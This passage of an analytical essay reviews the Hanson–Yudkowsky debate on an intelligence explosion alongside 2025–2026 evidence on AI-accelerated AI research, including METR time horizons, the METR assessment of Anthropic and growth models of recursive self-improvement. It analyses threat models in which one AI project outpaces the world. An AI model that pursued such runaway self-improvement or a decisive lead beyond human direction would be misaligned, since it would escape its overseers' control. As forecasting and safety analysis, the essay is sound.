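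But the selection pressure for intelligence may not have been constant. If people needed intelligence mainly to compete with each other, every gain raised the standard for everyone else, and the pressure grew as brains improved. Steady progress under increasing pressure is compatible with diminishing returns. Much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may also come from culture, which lets people build on what earlier generations learned. If so, a better individual brain can do less than the gap suggests.

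Computer chess is just as ambiguous. Each doubling of a program's speed has tended to add a roughly constant number of points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Measured in rating points, the returns appear to diminish sharply, because exponentially more computing power produces only linear gains. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so equal steps in rating are exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent. A gain of 70 points, for example, multiplies those odds by about 1.5. Chess programs also do not write their successors, and neither scale measures how much a better thinker gains at designing thinkers.

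### What AI now contributes to AI research

The best recent evidence comes from AI companies, whose systems now do part of the research that produces the next systems. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The essay also reports that Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It states that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point is "not inevitable".

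Writing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, put the eightfold figure into several standard economic models, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In all of them, coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. It calls this length the model's "time horizon". In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. Public models reached time horizons of as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

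The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human completion times to METR's analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

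METR's tasks also favor work that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is a serious gap for the feedback argument, because choosing what to try next is a large part of research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, with no human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The rise partly depends on which tasks researchers chose to hand over. It overstates the agents' improvement if researchers learned what agents are good at,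 and understates it if they grew more ambitious. Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the company data to dispute extrapolations from METR's chart. He compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those from work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. He considered the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anybody. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary research.

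None of these figures shows whether progress itself has sped up. METR addressed that question in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. On a combined index of benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8). With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

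This is the closest anyone has come to observing the loop Yudkowsky described, although people still direct it. Outsiders cannot check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Whether the loop gets stronger

In an intelligence explosion, each gain in ability speeds up the next, so a one-time doubling of the pace does not qualify. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

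A simple growth model shows how the stages combine. Let A be the ability of AI systems, and hold computing power fixed. Suppose that research effort grows in proportion to A^α, and that the effort needed for each further percentage gain in A grows in proportion to A^β. Then

(dA/dt)/A = c · A^(α − β)

where c is a constant. If α is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If α is smaller, growth slows down. Davidson's first two stages determine α and his third determines β. The chip designers are the case where α = 1 and r = 2^β, so their threshold at r = 2 is the same as α = β.

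Davidson thinks METR's findings raise the likely value of α, because a moderate improvement in the models led to a large increase in research labor. He thinks the findings lower β only a little. Some of the recent speed-up came from new training methods, especially reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which made progress easier for a given effort. He concludes that the loop "still could go either way". He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if it doesn't accelerate after that.

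Limited computing power is the factor most likely to keep α low. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, so if they think faster but have the same number of chips, they spend more of their time waiting, like the chip designers in the last row of the table. On the strictest version of this view, extra labor achieves almost nothing unless computing power also grows faster. Davidson considers that version refuted because the pace roughly doubled even though computing power did not grow any faster than before.

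Milder versions survive, such as one in which no amount of labor can shorten a share s of the original research time. The pace could then rise by at most a factor of 1/s. If AI labor accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has raised the pace about 1.8 times, so s can be at most about 56%. A share of 25% would fit the evidence equally well and would stop the acceleration at four times the old pace. Davidson also raises the possibility that some better algorithms only emerge when developers train larger models, in which case a project with a fixed stock of chips would not find them.

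OpenAI's experience is consistent with a limit that takes effect later. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but available computing power had also grown, and OpenAI expects that computing power could matter more as other obstacles shrink. At Anthropic, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help most in estimating s.

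## Whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world

A feedback loop in AI research could become very strong and still be spread across many companies. One project could outgrow everyone else only if it kept its gains to itself and managed without most of what others produce. UberTool, the imaginary company in Hanson's thought experiment, tries to do this.

### UberTool and Engelbart

In "Fund UberTool?", Hanson asked readers to imagine being venture capitalists reading the business plan of a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It will sell a few minor patents but use its best tools only in-house, to make better tools, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson granted that such bursts of mutual improvement happen, but said that they usually run out quickly and that no more than three in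 human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to help people think, which would in turn help them design better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and videoconferencing. Few people had understood so early what computers would be good for, and the team used its own inventions, but it still lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate among a large community of people who build and use them.

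Yudkowsky answered in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that Engelbart's tools had improved the wrong part of the work. If Engelbart expected word processing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold the share of their effort spent struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. Writers spend most of their effort thinking of good sentences and arguments, and a mouse does not change the brain that does this.

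Yudkowsky's second point was that a project speeds up only slightly by improving its own productivity if most of the improvements it depends on come from outside. If it makes a share f of those improvements and raises its own productivity by g, its total progress speeds up by only about f × g. In his example, a team that creates 1% of the progress it uses and becomes 50% more productive speeds up its total progress by 0.5%. An AI project could be different because its tool is a mind, which could take over more and more of the thinking that outsiders had done. As it did, f would rise towards 1.

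Hanson and Yudkowsky explained Engelbart's failure in much the same way: most of the progress he needed came from other people. Yudkowsky's answer implies that an AI would have to do that work itself, but a project that starts small would need to replace a great deal of it before its private gains mattered much. His post on nanotechnology, "Total Nano Domination", suggests why others might keep up in the meantime. A machine can make 50%, 90% or 99% of its own parts, so by the time one country has machines that copy themselves completely, its rivals may have machines that almost do. The same could be true of AI systems that automate half of AI research, then 90%.

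### What makes a lead large

In "Friendliness Factors", Hanson listed fifteen things that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. A design is "lumpy" if a few choices account for most of its quality, and whoever gets those choices right can be far ahead. Cumulative advantage means winning one round helps a competitor win the next. Other factors keep leads small. Information leaks let rivals copy the leader, shared standards make it easier to use what they copy, and trade gives the leader's suppliers part of its gains.

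Hanson used these factors to explain why leads had shrunk over time. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, and chimpanzees could neither copy the first humans nor benefit from working with them. The first farmers and the first industrialists gained much smaller leads, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. He expected the leading nation in machine intelligence to dominate the world at most about as much as Britain did after the industrial revolution.

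A trend through so few cases is weak evidence. The explanation that leaks keep leads small is useful, but it does not entirely favor Hanson. Yudkowsky pointed out that biological brains cannot adopt improvements to an AI's code. If the explanation is right, AIs as a group might outgrow humans as thoroughly as humans outgrew chimpanzees, even if no AI outgrew the other AIs.

Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next improvement. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams of toolmakers.

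Hanson and Shulman applied these ideas to a race to build the first brain emulation. Hanson expected dozens of groups to compete once a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and he thought the first to succeed might not be the best at cutting costs afterwards. Shulman argued that the leader's emulated engineers could do this work, and he expressed the argument as a formula, ds/dt = h × e(s), where s is the research done so far, h is the project's hardware and e(s) is the number of researchers each unit of hardware can run. Research makes emulations cheaper, so the project can run more researchers, and a government could multiply h at once by handing over its server farms. Hanson called this a "basic economic confusion" because an owner who uses an emulation in-house gives up the rent it could earn elsewhere, and anyone else with money can pay for research too. Shulman answered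 that as long as only the leader knew how to make cheap emulations, its money would buy far more research than anyone else's, and that selling the emulations would give the secret away. Hanson's reasoning works if there is a market in emulated labor, so much depends on how long the leader can keep the secret. Shulman thought it was quite common to keep one for a few months.

### Trading what AIs learn

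Yudkowsky also thought that an AI's gains would be hard to share even if nobody kept them secret. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", he imagined two AIs running the same program that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. AIs of different designs would have even more trouble sharing what they had learned. Programmers in 2008 could get a database of chess games, but not a ready-made understanding of chess to plug into a new program. It was easier to have the new program learn from the data again.

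Improvements to an AI's code would be even harder to trade, because a change that helps one design may be meaningless in another. AIs smart enough to translate such changes could do AI theory themselves, and Yudkowsky thought a takeoff would already have begun by then.

Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that this variety was a sign of a young technology. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail tubes before most settled on whatever worked best. AI visionaries favored incompatible designs, but companies selling software had good reasons to share standards and components. He expected groups that did so to beat loners who started from scratch.

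### Knowledge or design

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this because they had different views of where ability comes from. If it comes mostly from accumulated knowledge, a newcomer must get that knowledge from the many people who hold it, but if a few insights into the design of minds are enough, one team might find them first.

Hanson's example was Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible and praised the "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" of Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky considered most of that knowledge fake. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol to see what it could still do. He expected that the chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, while Cyc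 could do only some counting and simple logic. Hanson objected that a person whose every word became a random symbol could not hold a conversation either.

By 2011 Hanson admitted that Cyc still did not learn fast, and that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. But he kept his general point, writing that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, and that the abilities of future superintelligences would come "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources". At Jane Street that year, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated existing AI from superhuman AI. He had earlier estimated that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996.

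In October 2017 Google's AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying any human games and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. It used one neural network where the previous version had used two. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that this favored his side of the debate. He argued that the program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and that one laboratory had pulled ahead without relying on a market of specialists for parts. He added that in about two years, without self-improvement, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far better than all of them. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

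Hanson replied that simple tools had long been superhuman at narrow tasks such as sorting lists. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, and expected work as broad as the world economy's to need complicated combinations of them. In an earlier post about computer Go, *How Different AGI Software*, he had accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a large advance in one product, but thought this was rare. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists evidence that could change his mind, including more examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system, and signs that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important design feature.

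Hanson was right that Go was a narrow test, but he also said that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries, which now looks much too slow. The language models that followed are a better test because they handle many subjects. Daniel Kokotajlo later commented on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's post (2017) that much of it also applied to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which one simple design and a lot of computing power had beaten more specialized programs.

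Hanson was right that AI would need what people had already learned, but wrong about how it would acquire that knowledge. In 2008 he wrote that AI builders would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and language models do this by training on an enormous amount of human writing. But in the same post he dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, which is roughly how developers train language models.

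### Scoring the debate

In 2023 a LessWrong user went through the whole book and scored its predictions. Using a single document made it harder to select only the best or worst forecasts. The user mostly counted claims that appeared several times and for which strong evidence had since emerged, and asked whether that evidence would have surprised Hanson's followers or Yudkowsky's more.

| Question | Better forecast, according to the scorer | Objection from commenters |
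|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky | Hanson's mistake was larger than this, because his view implied that deep learning could not work |
| Will AI come before brain emulation? | Yudkowsky, by a little | – |
| Can AI systems share what they learn? | Hanson | Developers mostly retrain from scratch, and merging models works only if they have a common origin |
| Can different systems use the same improvements? | Hanson | The scorer may have misunderstood Yudkowsky's claim |
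| Does computing power matter as much as algorithms? | Hanson | With today's algorithms, researchers could have gone far on 2008 hardware |

The scorer left open how much human knowledge AI needs and whether progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones. The scorer put Hanson slightly ahead overall, but thought other weightings could give anything from a tie to a clear win for him. Some commenters thought Yudkowsky had done better. One suggested that a prediction people still disagree about after the evidence is in may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting.

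The point about computing power most weakens Yudkowsky's original picture of an AI growing unnoticed in a basement, because an AI that needs huge numbers of chips has to get them from somebody, which takes time and attracts attention. But very few organizations can afford that many chips, and Hanson's own list includes fewer competitors and less equal resources among the factors that make the best more likely to be far ahead of the second best.

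Yudkowsky thinks that events went further in his direction than he had argued. By the early 2020s he was saying that surprisingly simple systems had learned to generalize, and that they improved very fast with more computing power. The scorer found no clear prediction of this in the book, and another LessWrong commenter thought that deep learning had contradicted both men in different ways. Yudkowsky also conceded that AI might exceed human ability in interesting ways without recursive self-improvement, and might stay short of superintelligence for a while before a foom. This is a substantial change from 2008, when he expected that programmers would not push an AI smoothly to the level of a very smart human and beyond without an intelligence explosion.

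Hanson has changed his mind less. In *Foom update*, Hanson (2022) wrote that people usually wait for concrete examples of a new thing before they think about how to control it, and that nobody in the year 1000 could have planned usefully for cars. A month later, in *Why not wait on AI risk*, Hanson (2022) wrote that it seemed years since others in the discussion had engaged with him. In his 2023 essay *What are reasonable AI fears*, he said that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. A reader replied that the first two tend to go together, since an AI that can improve itself would probably also advance quickly. If so, the combination is less unlikely than it would be if the three were independent. Waiting for examples is reasonable only if the first one leaves enough time to respond,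 which is part of what Yudkowsky disputes.

### Leads in 2025 and 2026

Recent competition has mostly gone as Hanson expected. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, about four months after OpenAI previewed its first model of this kind. R1 was open-weight, so anyone could download the trained model. DeepSeek also trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's answers, which made them much better at mathematics. This technique, called distillation, avoids the obstacle Yudkowsky described. The smaller model still does its own learning, as he expected, but its training data contains much of what the larger model has learned.

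Secrecy limits this kind of copying, since a rival cannot distill a model it cannot use. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading companies' models, and those companies have stronger models they have not released.

A lag of several months matters more when growth is faster. If a follower repeats the leader's path after a delay L, and ability doubles every T, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T). With a six-month lag and the 3.6-month doubling time of METR's time horizons, the leader's models can handle tasks about three times as long as the follower's. If ability doubled every month, the factor would be 64, and if it doubled every week, about 67 million. This is also a problem for Hanson's view, because he expected the world economy to double at least monthly after the next transition. Many competitors could stay close at that speed only if copying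 also became much faster.

METR's study of Anthropic found that the company's progress had sped up more than progress across all developers, which is a first hint of whether a leader might pull away. If that difference lasted, Anthropic would steadily gain on the others. But the same numbers could also come from a company that was catching up, or from a single unusually good year.
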